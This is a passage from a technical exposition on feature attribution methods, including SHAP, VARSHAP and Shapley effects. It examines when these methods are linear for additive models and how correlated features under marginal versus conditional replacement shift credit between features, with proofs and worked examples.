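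Suppose the transcription factor is feature 1, the gene is feature 2 and the model is $f(x) = x_2$. The surrogate predicts $x_2$ as $0.8\,x_1$, the input is $(1, 1)$ and the reference point is $(0, 0)$. On the straight line between the two points, both features rise by 1, and the surrogate's prediction of feature 2 rises by 0.8. The method therefore gives the transcription factor a score of 0.8 and the gene the remaining 0.2. Linearity for additive models would require the gene to get a score of 1, as it would in a model with no other feature.

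Michiels and colleagues state that their method is complete but linear only under preconditions on the causal graph and the surrogate. If both stay the same for all models, linearity in the model follows from their formula, because each score is an integral of the model's slopes multiplied by factors that don't depend on the model. In that case, the method in the example is complete and linear in the model, but not linear for additive models. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. A biologist looking for what causes a cell's response may well want to credit the transcription factor, whereas someone checking which inputs the model uses would find its score of 0.8 misleading.

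The condition on dropping features is also necessary. Multiplying every SHAP score by the number of features gives a method that is still linear in the model and still has the dummy property, but is not linear for additive models, as the previous section showed.

### Why the converse fails

For an additive model with independent perturbations, VARSHAP scores each feature by the negative of the variance it contributes to the output. Let feature 1 have variance 1. In the model $f(x) = x_1$ it scores $-1$. The model $x_1 + x_1$ is the sum of two copies of $f$, so linearity in the model would require a score of $-2$, but the score is $-\mathrm{Var}(2X_1) = -4$. Gajewski and colleagues show that in linear regression, feature $j$ with coefficient $w_j$ scores $-w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, so doubling a coefficient quadruples the score.

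This is consistent with linearity for additive models, because both terms belong to the one sub-model $f_1(x_1) = 2x_1$ and the definition does not relate the score of $2x_1$ to the score of $x_1$. The definition requires that contributions of different features not affect one another, but it allows two functions of the same feature to combine in any way.

The difference matters for ensembles. If one model returns $x_1$ and another returns $-x_1$, their average is always 0. Feature 1 has a variance score of 1 in each model but 0 in the average. An analyst who averaged the two scores would wrongly conclude that the ensemble depends on feature 1.

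A complete method that is linear for additive models is also linear in the model on those models. Its scores there are $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, which double when $f_j$ doubles and add up when two sub-models are added.

Once interactions come in, even completeness doesn't help. Consider a rule that uses marginal SHAP for additive models and, for every other model, gives feature 1 the entire difference $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ and the other features nothing. This rule is complete and linear for additive models, although it is plainly useless: in the model $x_2 x_3$, all the credit goes to a feature that the model does not use. To see that it isn't linear in the model, take

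$$f(x) = x_1 x_2, \qquad g(x) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

at $(1, 1)$, with reference point $(0, 0)$. Neither model is additive and both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so the scores are $(1, 0)$ for each model and $(2, 0)$ in total. But $f + g$ is the additive model $x_1 + x_2$, whose scores are $(1, 1)$.

Linearity in the model prevents such jumps. Together with the dummy property and the condition on dropping features, it also determines feature 1's score in the model $f_1(x_1) + x_2 x_3$, which linearity for additive models does not determine. Feature 1 must get the score of $f_1$, because the product does not depend on feature 1 and so contributes nothing to its score.

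For complete methods with the dummy property, the definition of Bilodeau and colleagues is weaker than linearity in the model. This makes their impossibility theorem more general, because it covers every such method that is linear in the model and also some that are not.

### Cost sharing and cooperative games

Economists studied much the same requirement earlier, in the theory of cost sharing. Several agents each demand some amount of a good, and the total cost must be divided among them. The cost is *separable* if it has the form $c_1(q_1) + \dots + c_p(q_p)$, where $q_i$ is agent $i$'s demand. For example, two farms might draw water through separate pipes that cost 300 and 500 to run. If the first farm paid more than 300, it would be subsidising the second.

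Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, apply cost-sharing theory to attribution. They divide the change in a known function between an initial point $r$ and a final point $s$ among its variables. The function corresponds to the cost, the variables to the demands, and completeness to the requirement that the payments cover the cost exactly. Unlike a cost share, an attribution can sensibly be negative. Their additivity axiom says that the attributions of $f_1 + f_2$ are the sums of those of $f_1$ and $f_2$. They justify it with systems that add up the results of independent sub-processes, since one can compute the attributions for each sub-process separately.

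For separable functions they prove that additivity and the dummy property leave only one method, which gives variable $i$

$$f_i(s_i) - f_i(r_i) .$$

The proof is the same as the one above, except that it uses completeness, which is part of their definition of attribution, instead of the condition on dropping features. After this short lemma, they turn from separable functions to products, such as an advertiser's spending, which is the number of clicks times the cost per click. In this theory, the property that Bilodeau and colleagues assume of a method therefore follows from more general axioms.

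Sun and Sundararajan also quote a theorem that helps explain why separable costs are so easy to divide. Every cost-sharing method with additivity and the dummy property is a *path method*. Such a method lets the demands grow from zero to their final levels along some path, or averages over several paths, and charges each agent for the rise in cost that its own growing demand causes. If $\gamma_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s demand at time $t$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, its charge for a separable cost is

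$$\int_0^1 c_i'(\gamma_i(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt = c_i(q_i) - c_i(0) .$$

The path has dropped out of the result. It can matter only if one agent's demand affects the cost of serving another.

In the theory of cooperative games, the counterpart of an additive model is an *additive game*, in which the members of a group achieve together exactly what they would achieve separately:

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} v(\{i\}) .$$

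In an additive game, the natural share of player $i$ is $v(\{i\})$, the player's own worth. Game theorists call the requirement that each player receive this share the *projection axiom*. It is distinct from Shapley's additivity axiom, which concerns the sum of two arbitrary games, so game theory has the same pair of similar names as the attribution literature.

In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981) use the projection axiom to define *semivalues*, a family of rules that includes the Shapley value. A semivalue is linear in the game, treats players symmetrically, satisfies a positivity condition and leaves additive games fixed. It need not satisfy efficiency, the game-theoretic form of completeness. In an earlier version of the work, Neyman, Dubey and Weber call efficiency a natural requirement if the aim is fair division, but ask which rules remain without it.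 Without efficiency, another condition has to fix the scale of the shares, because twice the Shapley value is also linear and symmetric. The projection axiom excludes this doubled value, which would give a player in an additive game twice her own worth.

With marginal replacement, an additive model leads to an additive game. Each absent feature contributes its sub-model's average, so

$$v(S) - v(\varnothing) = \sum_{j \in S} \big(f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]\big) .$$

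A semivalue therefore gives feature $j$ of an additive model the score $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, whether or not the method is complete on other models. The Banzhaf value, for example, is a semivalue that averages the changes $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$ with equal weight on every set $S$. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ with reference point $(0, 0, 0)$, feature 1 changes the output only when it joins $\{2, 3\}$, one of the four sets it can join. Each feature gets $\tfrac14$, so the scores sum to $\tfrac34$ instead of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature $\tfrac13$ here, but it agrees with the Banzhaf value on every additive model.

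## Why variance-based attributions need independent perturbations

Correlations between features affect the variance of a sum but not its average. The variance is larger than the sum of the terms' variances when the terms tend to rise and fall together, and smaller when they tend to offset each other. A method that scores features by variance therefore depends on how the features are related under the perturbation distribution.

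### How VARSHAP computes a score

VARSHAP, the method of Gajewski and colleagues, draws replacement values from a Gaussian centred on the input $x$. The covariance matrix is diagonal, with the entries $\alpha\hat\sigma_j^2$, so the features vary independently and the size of each feature's shifts follows its spread in the training data. The value function is the variance of the output that remains while the features in $S$ stay fixed:

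$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x_S, X_{-S})\big).$$

Fixing feature $j$ as well changes this variance from $v(S)$ to $v(S \cup \{j\})$. The size of the reduction can depend on which features are already in $S$, so VARSHAP averages over all sets with the Shapley weights, here written $\omega(S)$:

$$\Phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \omega(S)\,\big[v(S) - v(S \cup \{j\})\big].$$

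This is the formula in the paper's appendix, where a reduction in variance counts as positive. The main text subtracts in the opposite order, so its score for linear regression is $-w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$ instead of $+w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$. We use the positive version from here on because it is easier to read.

In the running example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2^2$ at $x = (1, 0)$ with perturbations of variance 1, the output's variance is 6 when both features vary, 2 when feature 1 is fixed, and 4 when feature 2 is fixed. The scores are therefore 4 and 2, which are the earlier scores of −4 and −2 with their signs reversed.

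If we move the input to $(1, 3)$, where the parabola is steep, feature 2's score rises to $\mathrm{Var}(X_2^2) = 4 \cdot 3^2 + 2 = 38$, while feature 1 still scores 4. For small $\alpha$, VARSHAP behaves much like a squared gradient, because the score of a smooth sub-model is close to the perturbation variance times the square of the sub-model's slope at $x_j$, unless that slope is zero.

Each feature in the running example reduces the variance by the same amount whether we fix it first or last. With an interaction, the reduction depends on the order. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, again with unit variances, the output's variance is 3 when both features vary and 1 when only one does. Fixing either feature first removes 2, and then fixing the other removes 1, so each feature's score is the average, 1.5.

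### The linearity proof

Let $f = f_1 + \dots + f_p$ be an additive model. Once we fix the features in $S$, their sub-models contribute constants, which have no effect on a variance:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{l \notin S} f_l(X_l)\Big).$$

The next line is the only one that uses independence:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{l \notin S} f_l(X_l)\Big) = \sum_{l \notin S} \mathrm{Var}\big(f_l(X_l)\big) \qquad \text{(independent perturbations).}$$

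Fixing feature $j$ removes exactly one term from the sum on the right, so

$$v(S) - v(S \cup \{j\}) = \mathrm{Var}\big(f_j(X_j)\big)$$

for every $S$ that does not contain $j$. The Shapley weights add up to 1, and the weighted average of a constant is that constant:

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \mathrm{Var}\big(f_j(X_j)\big).$$

This is also the score $f_j$ gets as a model on its own, so VARSHAP is linear for additive models when the perturbations are independent.

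The proof does not depend on the Gaussian's bell shape or on the specific Shapley weights. Any weights that sum to 1, such as the Banzhaf value's, would give the same result.

### Why the deviations are squared

The variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. Gajewski and colleagues argue that the square is the only suitable choice. They let $v(S)$ be the average of $d(\text{output} - \text{average output})$ for some continuous function $d$, with $d(0) = 0$, $d(-x) = d(x)$ and $d(1) = 1$. They also require that independent deviations $A$ and $B$, both with mean zero, contribute additively:

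$$\mathbb{E}[d(A + B)] = \mathbb{E}[d(A)] + \mathbb{E}[d(B)] .$$

To see what this implies, let $A$ be $s$ or $-s$ depending on the toss of a fair coin, and let a second coin decide whether $B$ is $t$ or $-t$. The sum takes the values $s+t$, $s-t$, $-s+t$ and $-s-t$ with equal probability. Because $d$ ignores signs, the condition becomes

$$d(s+t) + d(s-t) = 2d(s) + 2d(t).$$

Setting $s = kt$ gives $d((k+1)t) = 2d(kt) + 2d(t) - d((k-1)t)$. Starting from $d(0) = 0$, we get $d(2t) = 4d(t)$, then $d(3t) = 8d(t) + 2d(t) - d(t) = 9d(t)$, and by induction $d(kt) = k^2 d(t)$ for every whole number $k$. With $t = 1/b$ and $k = b$, this gives $d(1/b) = d(1)/b^2$, so $d(a/b) = (a/b)^2$ for every fraction. Continuity extends the formula to all real numbers.

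The argument works under slightly weaker assumptions. We don't need to assume $d(0) = 0$, because it follows from setting $s = t = 0$ in the equation. We can also replace continuity with measurability, which practically any function one can write down satisfies. *Functional equations and martingales* (2019) uses probability theory to prove that every measurable solution has the form $\lambda x^2$.

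The case for the variance depends on the symmetry condition $d(-x) = d(x)$, which treats upward and downward deviations alike. The cube is also additive for independent deviations with mean zero, since the mixed terms $3A^2B$ and $3AB^2$ average to zero. The function $(x^2 + x^3)/2$ therefore meets every condition except symmetry, and an analyst who cares more about upward than downward surprises could reasonably prefer it.

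The average absolute deviation treats positive and negative deviations alike, but it is not additive. Two independent coin tosses worth $\pm 1$ each have an average absolute deviation of 1. Their sum also has an average absolute deviation of 1, not 2, because it is $\pm 2$ half of the time and 0 otherwise.

No choice of $d$ could also be additive for dependent deviations. If $B$ always equals $-A$, the sum is always zero, and with $A = \pm s$ the condition becomes $0 = 2d(s)$ for every $s$. The independence assumption is therefore part of the justification for using the variance, as well as a convenience in the linearity proof.

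### Marginal replacement with dependent features

Now suppose that the perturbation distribution $\mu$ relates the features to one another, for instance because an analyst copies all absent values from the same randomly chosen person. With marginal replacement, the absent features still ignore the fixed ones. The first line of the proof survives, but the variance of the sum now includes covariances:

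$$v(S) = \sum_{l \notin S} \mathrm{Var}(f_l) + \sum_{\substack{k,\,l \notin S \\ k \neq l}} \mathrm{Cov}(f_k, f_l),$$

where $f_l$ is short for $f_l(X_l)$. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to move together and negative if they tend to offset each other.

Each pair appears twice in the second sum. Fixing feature $j$ therefore removes $\mathrm{Var}(f_j)$ and also $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_j, f_k)$ for every feature $k$ that is still absent. If we fix the features one at a time in random order, $k$ is still absent when $j$'s turn comes with probability one half. On average, the factor of 2 cancels:

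$$\Phi_j = \mathrm{Var}(f_j) + \sum_{k \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(f_j, f_k) .$$

The right side equals $\mathrm{Cov}(f_j, f)$, the covariance between the feature's own sub-model and the whole output. The covariance terms are a form of *leakage*, the part of a feature's attribution that comes from other features' sub-models, values or distributions.

In finance, *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) uses the same formula to divide the variance of a portfolio's return among its assets. It builds up the variance by adding assets one at a time, whereas VARSHAP removes variance by fixing features one at a time. Reversing the order turns one calculation into the other. Shapley values usually take much more computation as the number of players grows, but these can be computed directly from the covariance matrix.

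Take $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, with perturbations of variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The sub-models have variances 4 and 1 and covariance $2\rho$, so the scores are

$$\Phi_1 = 4 + 2\rho, \qquad \Phi_2 = 1 + 2\rho .$$

Linearity for additive models requires scores of 4 and 1, which the method gives when $\rho = 0$. The scores change to 5 and 2 when $\rho = 0.5$, and to 3 and 0 when $\rho = -0.5$, even though the model and the variance of each feature stay the same.

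Feature 2 scores 0 even though the model uses it. With $\rho = -0.5$, the output's variance is 3 when both features vary. If we fix feature 2 first, the variance rises to 4, because feature 2 no longer offsets part of the variation in $2x_1$. If we fix it second, the variance falls from 1 to 0. The score is the average of these two reductions, −1 and +1, which is 0.

When the correlation is below −0.5, feature 2 gets a negative score. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues interpret negative scores as a reward for hedging, which makes sense for an asset that makes the whole portfolio safer. A negative score is harder to defend as a measure of how much the model uses a feature, particularly since an unused feature scores 0 and would rank above feature 2.

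Leakage stays within groups of related features. If the features in a group $J$ are independent of all the others, their scores add up to the variance of $\sum_{j \in J} f_j$, and features outside the group don't affect those scores. Reporting a single score for income and debts together therefore avoids leakage between them.

Features can be dependent in the data as long as their perturbed values are drawn independently. Even if income and debts are closely related among a bank's customers, an analyst can draw each separately, which makes all covariances between different features' sub-models zero. VARSHAP does this by default, although independent draws can produce implausible combinations of values.

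### The exact condition

Under marginal replacement, pairwise independence of the features is necessary and sufficient for the property to hold for all sub-models with finite variance.

Independence is sufficient by the covariance formula. If $X_j$ and $X_k$ are independent, so are $f_j(X_j)$ and $f_k(X_k)$, whatever the two functions are. Their covariance is zero, and only $\mathrm{Var}(f_j)$ remains.

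For the converse, suppose that the property holds for all sub-models. Choose two features $j$ and $k$ and any two sets of values $A$ and $B$. Let $f_j$ be 1 if $x_j$ lies in $A$ and 0 otherwise, let $f_k$ do the same for $x_k$ and $B$, and let all other sub-models be zero. The formula gives $\Phi_j = \mathrm{Var}(f_j) + \mathrm{Cov}(f_j, f_k)$, while the property requires $\Phi_j = \mathrm{Var}(f_j)$. The covariance must therefore vanish:

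$$0 = \mathrm{Cov}(f_j, f_k) = P(X_j \in A,\, X_k \in B) - P(X_j \in A)\,P(X_k \in B).$$

Since $A$ and $B$ were arbitrary, this is precisely the definition of independence for $X_j$ and $X_k$.

Pairwise independence is weaker than the full independence that Gajewski and colleagues assume. Suppose two features record the results of two fair coin tosses as 0 or 1, and a third feature is 1 if the results differ and 0 otherwise. Any two of the three features are independent, but together they determine the third. In the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, each feature contributes a variance of $\tfrac14$. The output is 0 with probability $\tfrac14$ and 2 otherwise, so its variance is $\tfrac34$, the sum of the three contributions.

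Zero correlation, on the other hand, is too weak. Let $X_1$ be standard normal and let $X_2 = X_1^2 - 1$. The second feature is a function of the first, but their correlation is zero, because $\mathbb{E}[X_1^3 - X_1] = 0$. For the model

$$f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2,$$

both sub-models have variance 2. They differ only by a constant on every draw, so their covariance is also 2. Each feature scores $2 + 2 = 4$, twice what it would score alone.

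Zero correlation is enough if all sub-models are straight lines, because $\mathrm{Cov}(w_j X_j, w_k X_k) = w_j w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k)$. It is also enough if the perturbations are jointly Gaussian, because uncorrelated features are then independent. But if the sub-models are curved and the reference population is non-Gaussian, a correlation matrix with zeros off the diagonal proves very little.

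### Conditional replacement and Shapley effects

Gajewski and colleagues suggest conditional perturbations as a way to improve VARSHAP's treatment of correlated features. Research on *global sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the variance of a simulation's output, indicates what would happen. Its *Shapley effects* use the value function

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\big),$$

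the part of the output's variance that one can predict from the features in $S$.

Shapley effects describe a whole population, while VARSHAP describes one input. But for a linear model with jointly Gaussian features, VARSHAP with conditional replacement would give exactly the Shapley effects, because the variance that remains after we fix the features in $S$ is the same for every input.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show that in an additive model with independent inputs, the Shapley effect of feature $j$ is $\mathrm{Var}(f_j)$, as linearity requires. They focus mainly on dependent inputs, for which an earlier approach could give negative importances. They consider this a conceptual flaw. Shapley effects cannot be negative, since knowing one more feature never reduces the share of variance one can predict.

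With two features, a feature's Shapley effect is the average of the output variance it explains when we learn it first and when we learn it second. Take $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ again, with unit variances and a correlation of 0.5. If we know only feature 1, the best guess for feature 2 is $0.5x_1$, so the best prediction of the output is $2.5x_1$, which has variance 6.25. If we already know feature 2, feature 1 has a remaining variance of 0.75, and learning it explains $4 \cdot 0.75 = 3$. The average is 4.625. For feature 2, the two numbers are 4 and 0.75, with an average of 2.375.

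Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive the general formula for two correlated Gaussian features. They divide the effects by the output's variance so that they sum to 1. Without this division, and with unit variances and coefficients $w_1$ and $w_2$, the effect of feature 1 is

$$\Phi_1 = w_1^2 + \rho w_1 w_2 + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\big(w_2^2 - w_1^2\big).$$

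The first two terms are the score under marginal replacement. The last one transfers part of the score from the feature with the larger coefficient to the other, until both are equal at $\rho = \pm 1$. For $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, the two kinds of replacement compare as follows:

| Correlation | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 2.4 and −0.6 | 1.44 and 0.36 | 1.8 |
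| −0.5 | 3 and 0 | 2.625 and 0.375 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 and 2 | 4.625 and 2.375 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 and 3 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 9 |

Conditional replacement avoids negative scores here, but it gives credit to features the model does not use. For the model $f(x) = x_1$, where the two features have correlation $\rho$, Iooss and Prieur find effects of $1 - \rho^2/2$ for feature 1 and $\rho^2/2$ for feature 2. When $\rho = 0.8$, the unused feature gets 32% of the variance, whereas marginal replacement gives it none.

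Owen and Prieur defend equal scores for features that determine each other. In their example, $f(x) = 10^6 x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1$ always equals $10^6 x_2$. The output is a function of $x_1$ alone and equally a function of $x_2$ alone, so both are equally useful for predicting it, even though feature 1 might seem far more important and the covariance formula gives it a score $10^{12}$ times as large. This is a good argument for someone deciding which quantity to measure, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to know which inputs a credit model uses, because changing $x_2$ alone would hardly affect the output.

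Other researchers also object to giving credit to unused features. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) reports that this phenomenon is known as "Shapley's joke" and proposes dividing the variance differently, using a proportional rule from game theory that can detect unused features.

Dividing the variance differently would not make the scores linear for additive models. If a method's scores always add up to the output's variance, the feature in a one-feature model must get the score $\mathrm{Var}(f_j)$. Linearity would require each feature to keep that score in the full model, so the separate variances would have to add up to the output's variance. At a correlation of 0.5, the separate variances in the example sum to 5, but the output's variance is 7. The remaining 2 must be assigned to the features, so at least one of them gets a different score than it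 would alone.

Pairwise independence is enough under marginal replacement but not under conditional replacement. In the two-coin example, take the model $f(x) = x_3$ and the input $(0, 0, 0)$. Once we know the first coin, learning the second reveals the third feature and removes its variance of $\tfrac14$. Conditional VARSHAP therefore gives each coin a score of $\tfrac16 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{24}$, although the model uses neither. Full independence rules this out, because knowing some features then reveals nothing about the rest.

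### Other measures of risk

In finance, the interplay between assets is often exactly what an analyst wants to see. Chen (2025), in *Explaining Risks*, extends Shapley values from single predictions to the riskiness of a model's output. The value of a set $S$ is the risk that remains if only the features in $S$ vary and the others stay at constant reference values. With variance as the measure of risk, asset $i$ in a portfolio gets

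$$\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i \sigma_j ,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its return and $\rho_{ij}$ its correlation with asset $j$. This is the covariance formula again.

The standard deviation is a more common measure of risk, as it has the same unit as the return itself. For two assets whose portfolio has the standard deviation $\sigma_P$, the formula that Chen obtains simplifies to

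$$\Phi_1 = \tfrac12\big(\sigma_P + \sigma_1 - \sigma_2\big) .$$

With $\sigma_1 = 2$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$, as in $2x_1 + x_2$, uncorrelated assets get scores of about 1.62 and 0.62, instead of the 2 and 1 they would get on their own. Independent perturbations therefore don't make this method linear for additive models. The scores equal the stand-alone risks only at a correlation of 1, when $\sigma_P$ equals $\sigma_1 + \sigma_2$ and diversification has no benefit.

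Chen also shows that linearity in the model is incompatible with completeness and the dummy property when the standard deviation measures risk. The model $x_1$ has the scores $(\sigma_1, 0)$ and the model $x_2$ has $(0, \sigma_2)$, so linearity would give the model $x_1 + x_2$ a total score of $\sigma_1 + \sigma_2$, which exceeds its risk at every correlation below 1. Chen therefore does not require linearity in the model for risk attributions. He proves that if merging portfolios never increases total risk, no asset in a portfolio gets a score above its stand-alone risk. The standard deviation meets this condition but the variance does not, which is why feature 1 could score 5 in the example above when its own variance was 4.

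## Correlated features when predictions are averaged

On additive models, correlations between features change the scores from VARSHAP but not those from marginal SHAP, which uses the average output instead of the variance. Correlations do change SHAP's scores under conditional replacement, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fault.

### Marginal SHAP under any distribution

Bilodeau and colleagues write marginal SHAP as an average over draws $X$ from $\mu$:

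$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_{S \not\ni j} \omega(S)\,\big(f(x_{S \cup \{j\}}, X_{-(S \cup \{j\})}) - f(x_S, X_{-S})\big)\Big],$$

where $\omega(S)$ is again the Shapley weight. The two inputs in the inner bracket differ only in feature $j$, which has its actual value $x_j$ in the first and the drawn value $X_j$ in the second. If $f$ is additive, every other sub-model has the same value at both inputs and cancels. The bracket is then

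$$f_j(x_j) - f_j(X_j),$$

whatever the set $S$. Since the weights add up to 1, the whole sum equals this difference as well, and averaging over the draws gives

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)] = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j).$$

The last step holds because the middle expression is SHAP's score for the one-feature model $f_j$. Marginal SHAP is therefore linear for additive models under every baseline distribution.

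The proof uses only one fact about probability, the linearity of expectation. The other sub-models cancel within each draw, before any averaging, so dependence between features does not affect the result. It can affect VARSHAP, because squaring the deviations produces the covariance terms described in the previous section.

In the running example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2^2$ at $x = (1, 0)$, suppose that the two reference features are always equal. For the draw $(0.5, 0.5)$, replacing the drawn value of feature 1 with the actual one changes the output by $2 - 1 = 1$, and replacing that of feature 2 changes it by $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$, whichever is replaced first. Over all draws, these changes average 2 and −1, the same scores as for independent features.

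### How conditional replacement moves credit

Now let the model be $f(x) = x_1$, which ignores feature 2, and let the reference features be jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. With conditional replacement the value function is

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = x_1, \quad v(\{2\}) = \mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2] = \rho x_2, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = x_1 .$$

Marginal replacement would give $v(\{2\}) = 0$, because the draws of feature 1 would ignore $x_2$. The Shapley formula turns the conditional values into

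$$\Phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(x_1 - 0) + (x_1 - \rho x_2)\big] = x_1 - \frac{\rho x_2}{2}, \qquad \Phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(\rho x_2 - 0) + (x_1 - x_1)\big] = \frac{\rho x_2}{2} .$$

At $x = (1, 1)$ with $\rho = 0.8$, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. They add up to 1, so completeness holds, but feature 1 alone would score 1 and the zero function would score 0. Changing the input to $(1, -1)$ leaves the output at 1 but changes the scores to 1.4 and −0.4, so the score of feature 1 depends on a feature that the model never uses.

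The same thing happens in any additive model of two features. Let

$$\delta_1(x_2) = \mathbb{E}[f_1(X_1) \mid X_2 = x_2] - \mathbb{E}[f_1(X_1)]$$

be the amount by which knowing $x_2$ shifts the expected value of $f_1$, and define $\delta_2(x_1)$ in the same way with the features exchanged. The Shapley formula then gives

$$\Phi_1 = f_1(x_1) - \mathbb{E}[f_1(X_1)] + \tfrac12\big[\delta_2(x_1) - \delta_1(x_2)\big],$$

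and feature 2 gets its own stand-alone score minus the same correction. Half of what $x_1$ reveals about $f_2$ goes to feature 1, and half of what $x_2$ reveals about $f_1$ goes to feature 2.

*RelShap* (2026) gives a one-sided example with the model $\alpha x_1 + \beta x_2$, where $x_1$ determines $x_2$ through a known rule and $X_2$ has mean 2.5. The method applies the rule only from $x_1$ to $x_2$, so $\delta_1 = 0$ and $\delta_2 = \beta(x_2 - 2.5)$. Compared with marginal SHAP, it shifts $\beta(x_2 - 2.5)/2$ of the attribution from $x_2$ to $x_1$.

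The leakage can also vanish by coincidence. In the running example with correlated Gaussian features, $\delta_1(x_2) = 2\rho x_2$ and $\delta_2(x_1) = \rho^2(x_1^2 - 1)$, and both are zero at $(1, 0)$. Conditional replacement gives 2 and −1 there, the same as marginal replacement. But at $(2, 0)$ with $\rho = 0.8$, conditional replacement gives 4.96 and −1.96 instead of 4 and −1. A programmer who tested the method at a single input could easily miss the problem.

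### Why independence removes the leakage

If the features are independent, the kept features carry no information about the absent ones, so both kinds of replacement give the same $v(S)$ for every model and every $S$. Conditional SHAP is then linear, as marginal SHAP is.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ and Gaussian features with mean 0. If the features are independent, both kinds of SHAP give the scores 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 have correlation $\rho$ and feature 1 is independent of both, the formula above gives 1, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$ under conditional replacement. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the scores of features 2 and 3 both approach 2.5, although their coefficients are 2 and 3.

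As with conditional VARSHAP, pairwise independence is not enough. In the two-coin example, conditional SHAP gives each unused coin a score of $-\tfrac1{12}$, leaving the third feature with $-\tfrac13$ instead of $-\tfrac12$.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* reaches the same division in a theorem on recovering a model's component functions, and shows that conditional SHAP needs the independence assumption. It presents this as a purely statistical argument for marginal replacement, whereas the better-known argument is causal.

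### The causal argument for marginal replacement

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) starts from the difference between observing a value and setting it. Suppose a hidden common cause influences three features, and all three influence an outcome. Among cases where feature 1 has an unusual value, the other two features also tend to have unusual values, so the average outcome reflects all three. If we instead set feature 1 to that value, the others keep their usual distribution, and any change in the average outcome is due to feature 1.

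Computing the effect of such an intervention normally requires knowing the causal structure. Janzing and colleagues avoid this requirement by separating a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Age may affect income in the world, but typing a different age into a credit model does not change the income field. Because the inputs cause the output but do not cause one another, setting the inputs in $S$ leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution, which is marginal replacement. Much of the later literature therefore calls marginal SHAP *interventional* and conditional SHAP *observational*.

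Janzing and colleagues' main counterexample has two binary features that are always equal, each value having probability one half, and the model $f(x) = x_1$. At $(1, 1)$, conditional SHAP gives each feature a score of $\tfrac14$, so the unused feature gets as much credit as the one that determines the output. They conclude that marginal replacement, which Lundberg and Lee had introduced as an approximation, is correct, and that better estimates of the conditional values would only make SHAP worse.

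This argument is convincing if the question is how the program responds to its inputs, but it doesn't show that this is always the question. Someone might instead want to know what would happen if an applicant got a better-paid job. The other fields might then change too, and neither kind of SHAP can be used to predict the result without a causal model of the applicant's life.

### The case for conditional replacement

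In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) recommend the change that Janzing and colleagues warn against. They want $v(S)$ to be the best guess at the prediction when we know only the features in $S$, which under squared error is the conditional average. By this standard, KernelSHAP, the common estimator that draws absent features from the training data without regard to the known ones, is a poor approximation whenever features are correlated.

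They propose several ways to estimate the conditional distributions, for example by fitting a Gaussian or by giving more weight to training examples that resemble $x$ in the known features. In simulations with a linear model of three Gaussian features, all of them were more accurate than the original KernelSHAP when the pairwise correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features, the average error per score was 1.182 for the original and 0.199 for the best alternative.

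Aas and colleagues measure these errors against exact *conditional* Shapley values, so their results can't show which values are the right target. This is clearest in the linear experiment, where the fitted model is additive and marginal SHAP gives each feature the score it would get alone. Apart from sampling noise, the error they attribute to KernelSHAP there is the leakage in the conditional values.

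Still, the choice can matter in practice. Aas and colleagues also explain a mortgage-default model with 28 features, which they sort into twelve groups. For one customer, the same group raises the predicted risk most under their method and lowers it most under the original KernelSHAP.

Their position is in some tension with their appendix, where they write that it would be "very odd" to give a nonzero score to a feature with no influence on the prediction. Conditional replacement gives feature 2 such a score in the model $f(x) = x_1$. They could reply that feature 2 influences the best guess at the prediction when feature 1 is unknown. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) adopts this view. It mainly uses conditional values and cites a distinction between a model's dependence on the information a feature carries and its algebraic dependence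 on the feature itself.

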